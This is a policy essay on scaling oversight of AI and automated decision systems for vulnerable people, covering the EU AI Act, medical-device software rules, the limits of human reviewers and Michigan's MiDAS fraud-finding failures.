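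The World Medical Association revised its *Declaration of Helsinki*, an international statement of medical research ethics, in 2024. In the American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki revised to modernize research ethics standards*, Jack Resneck describes "impassioned and consistent feedback" that excluding people by default had left enormous gaps in medical knowledge, especially about women, children and marginalised racial and ethnic groups. The declaration now states that the causes of vulnerability may be fixed or may change with the context. Under it, researchers should weigh the harms of excluding people against those of including them, and give specific support to those they include.

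The declaration still does not make inclusion the default. Under it, researchers should include people in particularly vulnerable situations only if they cannot do the study with a less vulnerable group, or if excluding these people would entrench or worsen their disadvantage. PREPARED, a European research-ethics project, objected to a draft that offered extra protection to "some" groups, because it thought everyone in a vulnerable situation should benefit. Wanting to keep some restrictions is understandable, because inclusion exposes some children to risk so that others can have safer treatment, and its value depends on the safeguards that come with it.

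### What an AI deployer can borrow

A hospital can test a new dosing tool on its neonatal ward by running it in the background while pharmacists set the doses as usual, then comparing the tool's doses with theirs. This would add almost no risk for the babies, and the hospital would learn how often the tool is wrong about newborns before anyone relied on it. Keeping the untested tool off the ward would also protect the babies there now, but the hospital would learn nothing that could help later ones.

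Subpart D's distinction between studies that may help the child and studies that will not is also useful here. A dosing tool may benefit the baby whose dose it recommends, but fraud-detection software does not benefit the honest claimant whose payment it stops. By the same reasoning, an agency should accept much less risk to her. The parallel is imperfect because researchers can abandon a study, while an agency has to check claims somehow, though it need not stop her payment first.

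Other safeguards also work without any personal relationship. An agency could give claimants an adviser who has no ties to the agency, like the advocate for a child who is a ward of the state. It could also compare error rates between groups of claimants, as the FCA expects firms to compare outcomes. It could make those groups narrow enough to pick out people with several problems at once.

The methods of the Mental Capacity Act and Rule 1.14 are much harder to copy. The lawyer can see her 84-year-old client alone, come back on a better day and notice that the client's son answers for her. The lawyer also owes her client loyalty and confidentiality, which makes it safer for the client to admit that she is confused. A bank's reviewer works for the bank, so a customer who discloses her dementia may reasonably worry about what the bank will do with the information. The subject is sensitive enough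 that the FCA and the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, issued a joint statement on how firms should handle such data (FCA and ICO, 2026). An AI deployer that wants to rely on individual assessment has to provide an assessor who has enough time and whom the affected person has some reason to trust.

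## What AI and medical-device rules say about vulnerable people

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans a few uses of AI, imposes detailed duties on a longer list of "high-risk" uses, and regulates most others lightly. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk either because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law already requires an outside body to check, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. A hospital's AI dosing tool would usually be high-risk for the first reason, as a medical device. Software that a public agency uses to grant, reduce or reclaim welfare benefits is listed in Annex III.

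This classification depends on what the software is for, so a dosing tool for healthy adults can be in the same class as one for newborns. The Act addresses vulnerability in separate provisions. In *Human vulnerability in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri (2024) points out that the Act defines 68 terms but not vulnerability, and that its wording on the subject varies between provisions. Rebrean and Malgieri (2025) have since tried to build a consistent interpretation in *Vulnerability in the EU AI Act*.

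### The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities people have "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives examples from the Commission's guidelines, such as an AI toy that keeps children playing by setting them increasingly risky challenges, and an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes.

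The ban forbids a system outright, so it doesn't change how much review there is, who does it or what error rate is acceptable. But vulnerability does affect what counts as significant harm under the ban. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, risks that might be acceptable for adults are often unacceptable for children and other vulnerable groups.

It would do little to protect the newborn or a claimant with no savings. A wrong dose injures the baby even if no one is exploited, and a wrongly suspended payment leaves the claimant short of rent whatever she decides to do.

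Malgieri also finds that the ban does not clearly cover gamblers, employees, victims of gender-based violence, or patients without a disability. The separate ban on manipulative techniques in Article 5(1)(a) may cover some of these cases, since it applies whoever the target is. Galli and Novelli (2024) argue in *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act and the One Missing* that everyone who deals with an AI system is vulnerable to some degree, depending on its design and use, and that "specific social situation" could be read to include this. Their reading would protect gamblers, but companies need to know in advance what the law forbids, and they could hardly do so if every user might be in a "specific social situation".

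The ban took effect in February 2025, and a year later no authority had announced any action under Article 5, according to another post in the Future of Privacy Forum's series. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The preamble to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes such images as violence against women in particular. A company can comply with this ban without working out who is vulnerable, because the ban is defined by the harm.

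### How a use becomes high-risk

Vulnerability matters more directly when the Commission decides whether to add a use to Annex III. Article 7(2) requires it to consider, among other things, any imbalance of power and whether the people at risk are "in a vulnerable position in relation to the deployer". The vulnerability may stem from "status, authority, knowledge, economic or social circumstances, or age". Malgieri considers this the Act's fullest account of vulnerability, because it treats vulnerability as a matter of degree that depends on a relationship.

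The Commission must also consider how severe the harm could be, whether people depend on the outcome and cannot reasonably opt out, and how easily the outcome could be reversed. Together these criteria largely overlap with the four components of vulnerability. Under the reversibility criterion, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. This weakens the argument that wrongly suspending a payment does no harm if the agency pays it later, at least when the claimant has lost her home or gone without medicine in the meantime.

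Adding a use to the list affects all three settings, because the Act's duties on oversight, reviewers and risk then apply to it. But those duties apply for everyone the use affects, rich or poor. The Commission can add a use only if it falls within an area that Annex III already covers, such as education, employment or policing. It could therefore be unable to add a companion chatbot that lonely teenagers rely on, even if the chatbot met most of the criteria.

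A provider can argue that a system with a listed use is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines reject the argument that a person makes the final decision if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. Software that proposes suspensions would therefore stay in the high-risk class if a clerk had to confirm every one.

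Under the draft guidelines, a company that promotes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use also cannot avoid the high-risk classification just by excluding that use in its terms of service. This resembles the reasoning in *Herrington*, where a railway board could not rely on a fence that it knew was broken. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026 and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

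### Considering children when judging risk

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, and make sure that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". Under Article 9(9), the provider must also consider during this process whether the system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, "as appropriate, other vulnerable groups". This provision is relevant to what error rate is acceptable, but the Act sets no rate.

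In a hypothetical example, a dosing tool gets 1% of adult doses and 4% of newborn doses wrong, and newborns are 5% of the patients. The overall error rate is 1.15%. If the provider sets a single limit of 1.5% for all patients together, the tool passes, even though it is four times as likely to get a newborn's dose wrong as an adult's. Article 9 requires the provider to consider newborns, but it does not require a stricter limit for them, or even the same limit.

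Article 9(8) of the EU AI Act requires providers to test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but the duty to consider vulnerable groups refers only to paragraphs 1 to 7, so it doesn't expressly cover this testing. The omission may be accidental. The duty does cover judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and a provider could hardly make that judgment for children without knowing how often the system is wrong about them. Article 13 separately requires the instructions for use to report performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate".

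Technical standards could fill in the detail, and a provider that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The EU had published only one such standard for high-risk systems by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updates. That standard covers quality management in the companies that provide these systems.

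### Who oversees the system, and how closely

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking), override an output and stop the system.

Article 14 does not mention vulnerability, but a regulator could reasonably read it as requiring closer oversight of newborns' doses, because a neonatal ward is a context of use and a wrong dose carries a greater risk there. The article does not specify how many doses a pharmacist must check, or whether the check must come before the baby gets the medicine. A hospital could therefore argue that a pharmacist watching a screen is enough on every ward.

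The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as using face recognition to pick a person out of a crowd. Under Article 14, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each checked and confirmed it. The use of this technology triggers the requirement, whether or not the person identified is vulnerable.

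EU or national lawmakers can also waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. One practical reason is that a small border post may have only one trained officer on duty at night. But Malgieri notes that the Act's preamble treats people in the migration and asylum system as vulnerable because they depend on what the authorities decide. The exception can therefore remove a safeguard from people who particularly need it.

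Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The qualifications a reviewer must have under this provision depend largely on how "necessary" is read. A parent could argue that paediatric training is necessary for checking a newborn's dose. The hospital could reply that any pharmacist is competent, and that Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own staff. The Digital Omnibus has softened a separate duty on staff training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they must take measures to support the development of that understanding.

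Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, and Article 86 gives people significantly affected by such a decision a right to an explanation. These rights would help a claimant who can use them, but they apply only to systems on the Annex III list. The Act therefore does not require a hospital to tell parents about a dosing tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

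### Impact assessments

Article 27 comes closest to requiring an institution to consider particular people. Before first using a system listed in Annex III, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess its effect on fundamental rights. Anyone who uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must do the same. The assessment must identify "the categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected", the specific harms they could suffer, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the deployer will do if a harm occurs, including how people can complain.

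A welfare agency that did the assessment required by Article 27 well would probably notice that a suspended payment is far worse for claimants without savings, and might decide to check those suspensions first. Malgieri reads the article as requiring deployers to analyse and mitigate vulnerabilities. But the article does not use the word "vulnerable", and an agency could list "benefit claimants" as a single category and describe the same oversight for all of them. The agency must send the results to the market surveillance authority but does not need its approval, whereas American research on children needs approval from a review board. The assessment can influence all three settings, but Article 27 does not require a change to any of them.

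The dosing tool again falls outside the rule, unless its use is also on the Annex III list.

### When the duties start

Most of these protections do not apply yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Lawmakers postponed the duties mainly because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would enforce the Act.

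According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an Annex III system already on the market before the new date is exempt from the duties unless its provider or deployer substantially modifies it. Public authorities, however, must bring their older systems into compliance by 2 August 2030. A welfare claimant may therefore wait nearly four more years for protection from software that her welfare office already uses.

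The delay addresses a reasonable concern that companies cannot follow standards that do not yet exist. It also means that people whom the Act describes as dependent on public benefits will be among the last to gain from the law.

### A grid for medical software

Medical-device regulators take the patient's condition into account more directly. In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, published a framework for *Software as a Medical Device*. The framework sorts software into four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest), based on the combination of how serious the patient's situation is and how the software's information is used.

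| Patient's situation | Used to treat or diagnose | Used to drive clinical management | Used to inform clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

A tool that recommends doses to a pharmacist would probably count as driving clinical management, which includes helping with the safe use of medicines. For adults in a serious but not critical condition, it would be in category II. The framework describes patients in a critical situation as fragile with respect to their disease, giving children as an example, and patients in a serious situation as not fragile. A version of the tool for newborns would therefore move up to category III.

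The framework also treats a serious situation as critical if lay people use the software without support from a specialist. The dosing tool would be in category II if it advised a pharmacist, but in category III if an adult followed the same advice alone at home. Part of the reasoning is that users have a chance to detect a wrong recommendation in less urgent situations. This consideration is close to *u* in the earlier formula for expected loss, the chance that an error goes uncorrected until too late.

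The grid does not add these risks together. Either a fragile patient or an unsupported lay user puts the software in the top row, so having both makes no difference. Software used by a parent alone at home with a sick newborn would be in the same category as software used by a specialist nurse on a neonatal ward, even though the parent is much less likely to notice a mistake. The grid also counts only medical fragility, so a patient who cannot afford a second opinion counts the same as one who can.

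The framework's categories indicate how much care the software needs, but they do not set an error rate or a number of checks. The framework is not law, and each country's regulator decides what to require. In 2025 the IMDRF added *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk*, which encourages manufacturers to describe the intended users, patients and setting in detail, and to use that description to work out how the software could cause harm. A manufacturer that did this would have to distinguish the parent from the nurse, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give the difference.

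### Colorado's right to appeal

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered decisions such as those on jobs, loans, housing, health care and essential government services. If a high-risk system contributed to a decision against someone, the act required the deployer to give reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. In 2025 legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 while they argued over how to rewrite it.

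The 2024 text also required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination on grounds that included age, disability and limited English. That protects some vulnerable people from being treated worse than others, but it does not entitle them to closer review. Poverty was not on the list. A right to appeal also puts the burden of starting the review on the affected person, so it does little for someone who has not noticed the error or cannot afford to wait for the outcome. (Other American states have passed narrower laws, some requiring licensed professionals to review certain decisions and some regulating companion chatbots.)

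### A duty to consider

Of these rules, only the IMDRF framework has a fixed step up in risk category when the patient is fragile, and it leaves regulators to decide what that means in practice. The AI Act mostly scales oversight to how a system is used. Its risk duties that mention vulnerable people require the provider to consider them, but let the provider decide what to do as a result.

There is a case for leaving open how providers must consider vulnerable groups. The same article has to cover dosing tools, exam-marking software and border checks, and no single error rate or number of reviewers would suit all of them. A strict rule for children could also lead providers to exclude them, as some research rules did. But a company can meet a duty to consider these groups by writing a paragraph in a file that the people affected will rarely see. The duty would be more effective if the provider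 had to report its error rate for each vulnerable group it had considered and justify any group for which the rate was higher.

National governments may be able to set stricter rules for their own agencies than the AI Act does. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that member states can add to Article 27, which sets only a minimum for public bodies that use AI, but not to the Act's duties on providers. If that is right, a country could require its welfare offices to have an official check any suspension of a household's only income before it takes effect, without waiting for the EU to define vulnerability.

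## How much human review, and when it catches errors

A welfare office that must check the payment suspensions its software proposes has to decide how closely to check them. It can have an official review all of them or a sample, before or after the payments stop. It can allow two minutes or twenty for each case, require one signature or two, and automatically send certain cases to someone more senior. It can also give claimants a right of appeal. These choices determine oversight intensity.

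Human review affects claimants through the residual error rate, *e*(1 − *d*), where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong and *d* is the share of those errors that reviewers catch and correct. If 5% of proposed suspensions are wrong and reviewers catch and correct 60% of those errors, 2% of the proposed suspensions are wrong and still take effect. If reviewers see only a random quarter of the cases, and catch and correct 80% of the errors in those, *d* is just 20%.

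Suppose an official has 480 minutes a day to review the 240 payment suspensions that the software proposes, 12 of which are wrong. The payment is the only income for 60 of the households. She could spend two minutes on every case, or eight minutes on each of those 60 and none on the rest. The figures below are invented, and assume that errors are equally common in both groups and that a two-minute review catches 20% of errors and an eight-minute review catches 70%.

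| Review | Wrong suspensions, 60 households with no other income | Wrong suspensions, other 180 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Two minutes on every case | 2.4 | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| Eight minutes on the 60 | 0.9 | 9 | 9.9 |

Concentrating human review on the 60 households lets slightly more errors through in total, but far fewer of them reach people who cannot wait for a correction.

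Some evidence suggests that a quick look at everything catches more errors for the same effort than a thorough look at a few things. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer, not a human one, on drafts with planted mistakes. The reviewer caught 32% of the mistakes when it looked up one item per draft, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Nine lookups spread over nine drafts would therefore catch nearly three times as many mistakes as nine lookups in one draft. That favours light review of everything if all mistakes are equally bad. But the experiment also counted a full check as 27 minutes of work and a missed mistake as 10 hours lost, so a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. For a person who would lose ten times as much from a mistake, or 100 hours, the threshold would fall to 0.45%.

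### Why reviewers catch less as volume rises

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit on reviewers' time as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs, *L* the time a proper review takes and *C* the reviewers' available time. When *V* × *L* exceeds *C*, reviewers must skip cases or hurry, and *d* falls either way. The model is theoretical, but it fits evidence from patent offices. When a promotion gave examiners fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid.

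An institution may not notice that *d*, the share of errors its reviewers catch, is falling, because it sees only the errors they catch. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions a month, 5% of them wrong, and *d* is 80%. Reviewers catch 40 errors and miss 10. If the volume triples and *d* drops to 30%, they catch 45 and miss 105. The number of caught errors in the monthly report barely changes, while about ten times as many people suffer an error that nobody caught. To measure *d*, an institution has to plant known errors among the cases or have someone else recheck a sample.

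Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. Naito calculates that doubling the staff postpones the overload by 2.6 years if the workload grows by 30% a year. The argument is strongest where anyone can submit work, as at a patent office. A hospital with a steady number of patients can probably keep up, and a welfare agency can set its software to flag fewer people.

Rare errors are also harder to catch. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites research in which people watching for a signal miss it more often as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. These misses can cancel out improvements in the software. If a dosing tool's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, but its reviewers go from catching 80% of errors to catching none, the error rate after review is 1% in both cases. Few reviewers would stop looking altogether, but a hospital cannot assume that they will check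 as carefully once the tool improves.

Reviewers in workplaces face some of the same pressure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company where each code reviewer approved more and more changes without comment, while the number of reviews with comments stayed fairly flat, though a reviewer can still read a change carefully and approve it without comment. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that software at a New York health system drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that never got a response. Those extra drafts gave staff more to review without helping the patients who got no response.

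### What an effective reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a reviewer can reliably reduce risk only if she meets four conditions. She needs the causal power to change the outcome, and enough knowledge to recognise the risk and choose the right response. She also needs self-control, including the ability to stay focused on the task, and intentions that fit the role.

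An official has no causal power if she can add a note to a case but the note cannot keep the payment from stopping. She lacks knowledge if her screen shows a claimant's average income but no payslips. Reviewing four hundred cases a day will exhaust her attention. A target for money recovered gives her a reason to allow doubtful suspensions, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not mention reviewers' motives.

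Meeting one condition does not make up for missing another. The nurses in the blood-thinner case had the power to withhold the injection, but the approvals on their screen misled them about what other staff had checked.

Sterz and colleagues warn that making reviewers answer for their decisions can backfire. If an official must file a report whenever she overrides the software, she may leave an error uncorrected because she cannot fully explain her doubt. An agency could reverse that incentive by asking for written reasons when she lets a suspension go ahead.

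### Evidence that reviewers miss errors

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them. Some policies restrict only decisions made "solely" by a computer, so an agency can comply by having an official approve each decision without reviewing it. Others rely on officials' discretion, but officials often override the software in the wrong cases. American judges, for example, frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants. A third group requires "meaningful" oversight supported by explanations, but explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more. Green also objects that a nominal reviewer makes a bad system look safe and takes the blame when it fails.

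Part of the evidence came from 2019 experiments in which Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict how risky it would be to release defendants before trial. Seeing an algorithm's score made the predictions more accurate, but they were still less accurate than the score alone. Participants also responded to the scores in racially biased ways.

Research on child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, was more encouraging. Software there scores reports of possible abuse or neglect, and call workers decide which families to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that when a fault produced wrong scores, workers overrode many of them. Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the software alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation, and that the workers reduced it to 9%. The workers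 knew what the caller had alleged, which was not factored into the score, whereas Green and Chen's volunteers had little information that the algorithm lacked.

Those studies involved older statistical tools. Experiments with newer systems have found similar weaknesses, though AI advice often helps on balance. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites meta-analyses in which clinicians using a language model did better on average than those without one. It also cites an experiment in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when the advice came with visual explanations.

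Automation bias can be very strong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

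Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 doctors multiple-choice questions about skin disease. The doctors answered alone, then saw an answer from Llama-4 Scout (no longer a new model) with citations to medical literature, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the paper's counts imply that the model alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. The model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the doctors finished with the right answer in 31 of those, so *d* is about 34%. They finished with a wrong answer in 67 cases where the model was right.

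Reviewers can also spoil correct outputs, so the residual-error formula needs another term. If *f* is the share of correct outputs they reject, the residual error rate is *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. For these doctors *f* was about 10%, which gives a residual error rate of about 17%, compared with 12.5% without a doctor. The doctors were answering test questions, not checking a patient's treatment, so these figures may not apply on a ward. A hospital would have to measure *e*, *d* and *f* before it could say that its reviewers make patients safer.

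Citations made the doctors much easier to mislead. When a doctor's first answer was right and the model's was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. Sterz and colleagues suggest having reviewers form their own view before they see the output. These doctors had done so, but convincing citations still misled them.

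Experts in other fields also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking AI assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct outputs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

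If 5% of 1,000 outputs are wrong, reviewers like the *EduPanel* experts would catch 22 of the 50 errors and object to 95 of the 950 correct outputs, so about four in five of their objections would be mistaken. This helps explain why overrides so often look harmful on average. But missing an error can do far more harm than raising a false alarm. If an official wrongly objects to a correct suspension, the agency pays a claimant for somewhat longer, whereas missing a wrong suspension may leave a household with nothing to live on. A reviewer who raises many false alarms can still be worth having in that setting, though much less so on a neonatal ward, where a false alarm delays medicine.

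### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let MiDAS, a computer system that followed fixed logic trees, decide most of its fraud cases without human review. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, summarises the claimants' complaint, which describes how the system worked.

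MiDAS compared claims with the wages employers reported, spreading each quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, much as Robodebt averaged income in Australia. When the result did not match a claim, the system sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that did not explain the suspicion. Certain answers, or no reply within ten days, automatically led to a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back plus a penalty of four times that amount, so $3,000 in benefits became a $15,000 debt. It could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

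An early state review found that 93% of the computer-only findings it examined were wrong, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The complaint puts the number examined at 22,427. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the final count, in which the agency reversed 85% of 40,195 computer-only findings and 44% of another 22,589 that the computer had started and then passed to an investigator. Investigators therefore missed thousands of false findings. The difference between the two rates doesn't measure how many errors they caught, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random and the count leaves out anyone they cleared.

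According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not meant to deceive anyone. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of the reversals in an interim review to averaging, even though the cases reviewed had some staff involvement.

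According to the complaint, Patti Jo Cahoo learned of a 2014 finding only in 2015, when she lost another job claim because of it, and she then lost her home. Kristen Mendyk, who had received benefits in 2009, heard of the accusation against her in November 2016 and filed for bankruptcy. Khadija Cole's first notice was a letter imposing a $29,000 penalty.

Claimants could appeal within 30 days, but many did not know there was anything to appeal. The agency sent questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using, and it sent some letters to old addresses or not at all. Staff told people who called later that the deadline had passed, though the complaint alleges that the agency left well over 90% of appeal-related calls unanswered. Claimants accused of fraud also lost their right to a free advocate. The appeals backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to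 FOX 17 (2016).

The agency counted 4,955 fraud cases resolved on appeal, about 7% of the total. Nobody had appealed the roughly 44,000 findings that the agency later reversed.

Compensation was slow and partial. The State of Michigan (2022) settled a class action after seven years, for $20 million according to Bridge Michigan. Only people from whom the agency first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 could be in the class. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a separate case over the same system, Sutton (2023) ruled for two agency supervisors because the four remaining claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

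### Protecting people who cannot appeal

Appeals catch an error only when the person wrongly treated appeals. If 7% of wrongly treated people appeal and every appeal succeeds, *d* is 7%. People who are ill, confused or without a fixed address are probably less likely to appeal, so their *d* is lower, and an institution that relies on appeals protects them least even though they need protection most.

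Three changes would have helped in Michigan without anyone having to identify vulnerable claimants. An official could have checked each finding before it took effect. The agency could have paused collection until it had evidence that the claimant had received the accusation and had a chance to answer. And when a claimant didn't respond, the agency could have tried to find them, whereas MiDAS treated silence as proof of fraud.

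Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. A ban on "solely" automated findings may not achieve much, as Green would predict. The complaint alleges that the staff who joined the process after August 2015 used no more discretion than the software had. A better rule would require officials to have their own evidence, such as weekly wage records from the employer, before confirming a finding.

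With a default in the person's favour, the agency will sometimes pay people it should not. If it recovers those payments as debts, the pause only postpones the claimant's hardship, so an agency that wants to protect claimants would write off what it paid during a review unless the claimant had been dishonest. Some decisions also have no safe default. Delaying a child abuse investigation may protect a wrongly accused family, but it may also leave an abused child in danger.

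Cases that are escalated automatically also need a second check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated AI-flagged reviews in SNAP, the American food-benefit programme. Under a combination of AI and ordinary review, 27 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors when reviewers corrected every real error that the AI flagged, but only 24 did when reviewers corrected 60% of them. Flagged cases received no further ordinary review in the simulation, so a reviewer's mistake was final. An agency could send a sample of flagged cases to a second official who has not seen the first official's decision, starting with cases in which the claimant did not reply.

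### The cost of waiting for review

Reviewing decisions before they take effect makes people wait, and the wait grows sharply as reviewers approach their capacity. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) treats access to food benefits as a queueing problem. In the simplest queueing model, with one queue and irregular arrivals, the average time to a decision is 1/(*μ* − *λ*), where *μ* is the number of cases the office can complete in a week and *λ* is the number that arrive. An office that can complete 100 reviews a week and receives 90 takes an average of a tenth of a week to reach a decision. With 98 arrivals the average is half a week, and with 99.5 it is two weeks. Requiring a second signature without adding staff may therefore turn a delay of hours into one of weeks.

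Reviewing AI output also takes time away from other work. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors, and warns that correcting a faulty AI draft can take up a doctor's time. Other patients then wait longer for that doctor. Buyers can reduce the burden by choosing software that needs less checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but to reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its outputs and the other 29.6%.

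A claimant whose payments continue during a three-week review loses nothing by the wait. Someone applying for a first payment may have no money for food in the meantime, so a slow review can harm her as much as a wrong refusal. An agency could therefore let approvals take effect immediately and check a sample later, hold refusals and suspensions until an official has reviewed them, and pay applicants provisionally if the official has not decided within a few days.

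A newborn with a serious infection is in danger from both a wrong dose and a late one, so a hospital cannot always hold an order until someone has reviewed it. The hospital could release the first dose of an urgent antibiotic if it falls within a fixed limit for the baby's weight, and have a pharmacist check the order before the second. Such a limit would probably also have stopped the tenfold dose of blood thinner, even on a weekend with no ward pharmacist.

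## Who is qualified to review

A reviewer needs to know the domain and have experience with the affected population. When an AI system recommends drug doses for newborns, a pharmacist from an adult ward may not notice that an ordinary-looking dose is far too large for a baby. The reviewer should also know where the system is likely to fail, for example because its developer tested it only on adults. The reviewer must have the authority and time to overrule the system, and should be independent of anyone who gains from its output. Independence is much easier to arrange in a hospital pharmacy than in an insurance company.

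Reviewers often have some of these five qualifications without the others. The school nurse in *Mazur v. Merck* knew the children's records but not the vaccine's dangers. A pharmacist who specialised in paediatrics still approved the tenfold dose of blood thinner.

Knowing how a system fails is the easiest of the five to overlook, because experts may assume it comes with knowing the subject. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, gives the example of routine mammograms. Suppose 1% of the women have cancer, and the test detects 90% of cancers but also flags 9% of healthy women. Among 10,000 women, it flags 90 of the 100 with cancer and 891 of the 9,900 without, so only about 9% of the flagged women have cancer. A radiologist who puts the chance at 90% is wrong by a factor of ten, even after reading every image correctly. The chance also depends on who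 is tested. If 10% of the women at a clinic for high-risk families had cancer, the same flag would be right about 53% of the time.

### Laws that name the reviewer

American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), which the governor signed on 28 September 2024, restricts who may refuse care on those grounds. According to AGORA's archived text, *California SB 1120* (2024), an AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues involved" may decide whether care is medically necessary.

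The law also requires the professional to consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and her individual circumstances. The tool may not rely solely on group data. When an insurer refuses a request, it must give the treating doctor the name and direct phone number of the professional responsible. It normally has five business days to decide, but no more than 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to her health. Other staff may still approve requests, so the scarce professionals can spend their time on decisions that go against the patient.

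An early version of the law, the California Legislature's *CA SB1120*, would have required only that a physician supervise the use of AI tools. The final law is stricter because the professional must make the decision, but neither it nor the California Department of Insurance's guidance for insurers, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), sets a minimum time for doing so. A regulator could read "specific clinical issues" as requiring a paediatrician for a baby's treatment. But the law does not require the reviewer to know how the tool fails, and she may work for the insurer that saves money when she denies treatment.

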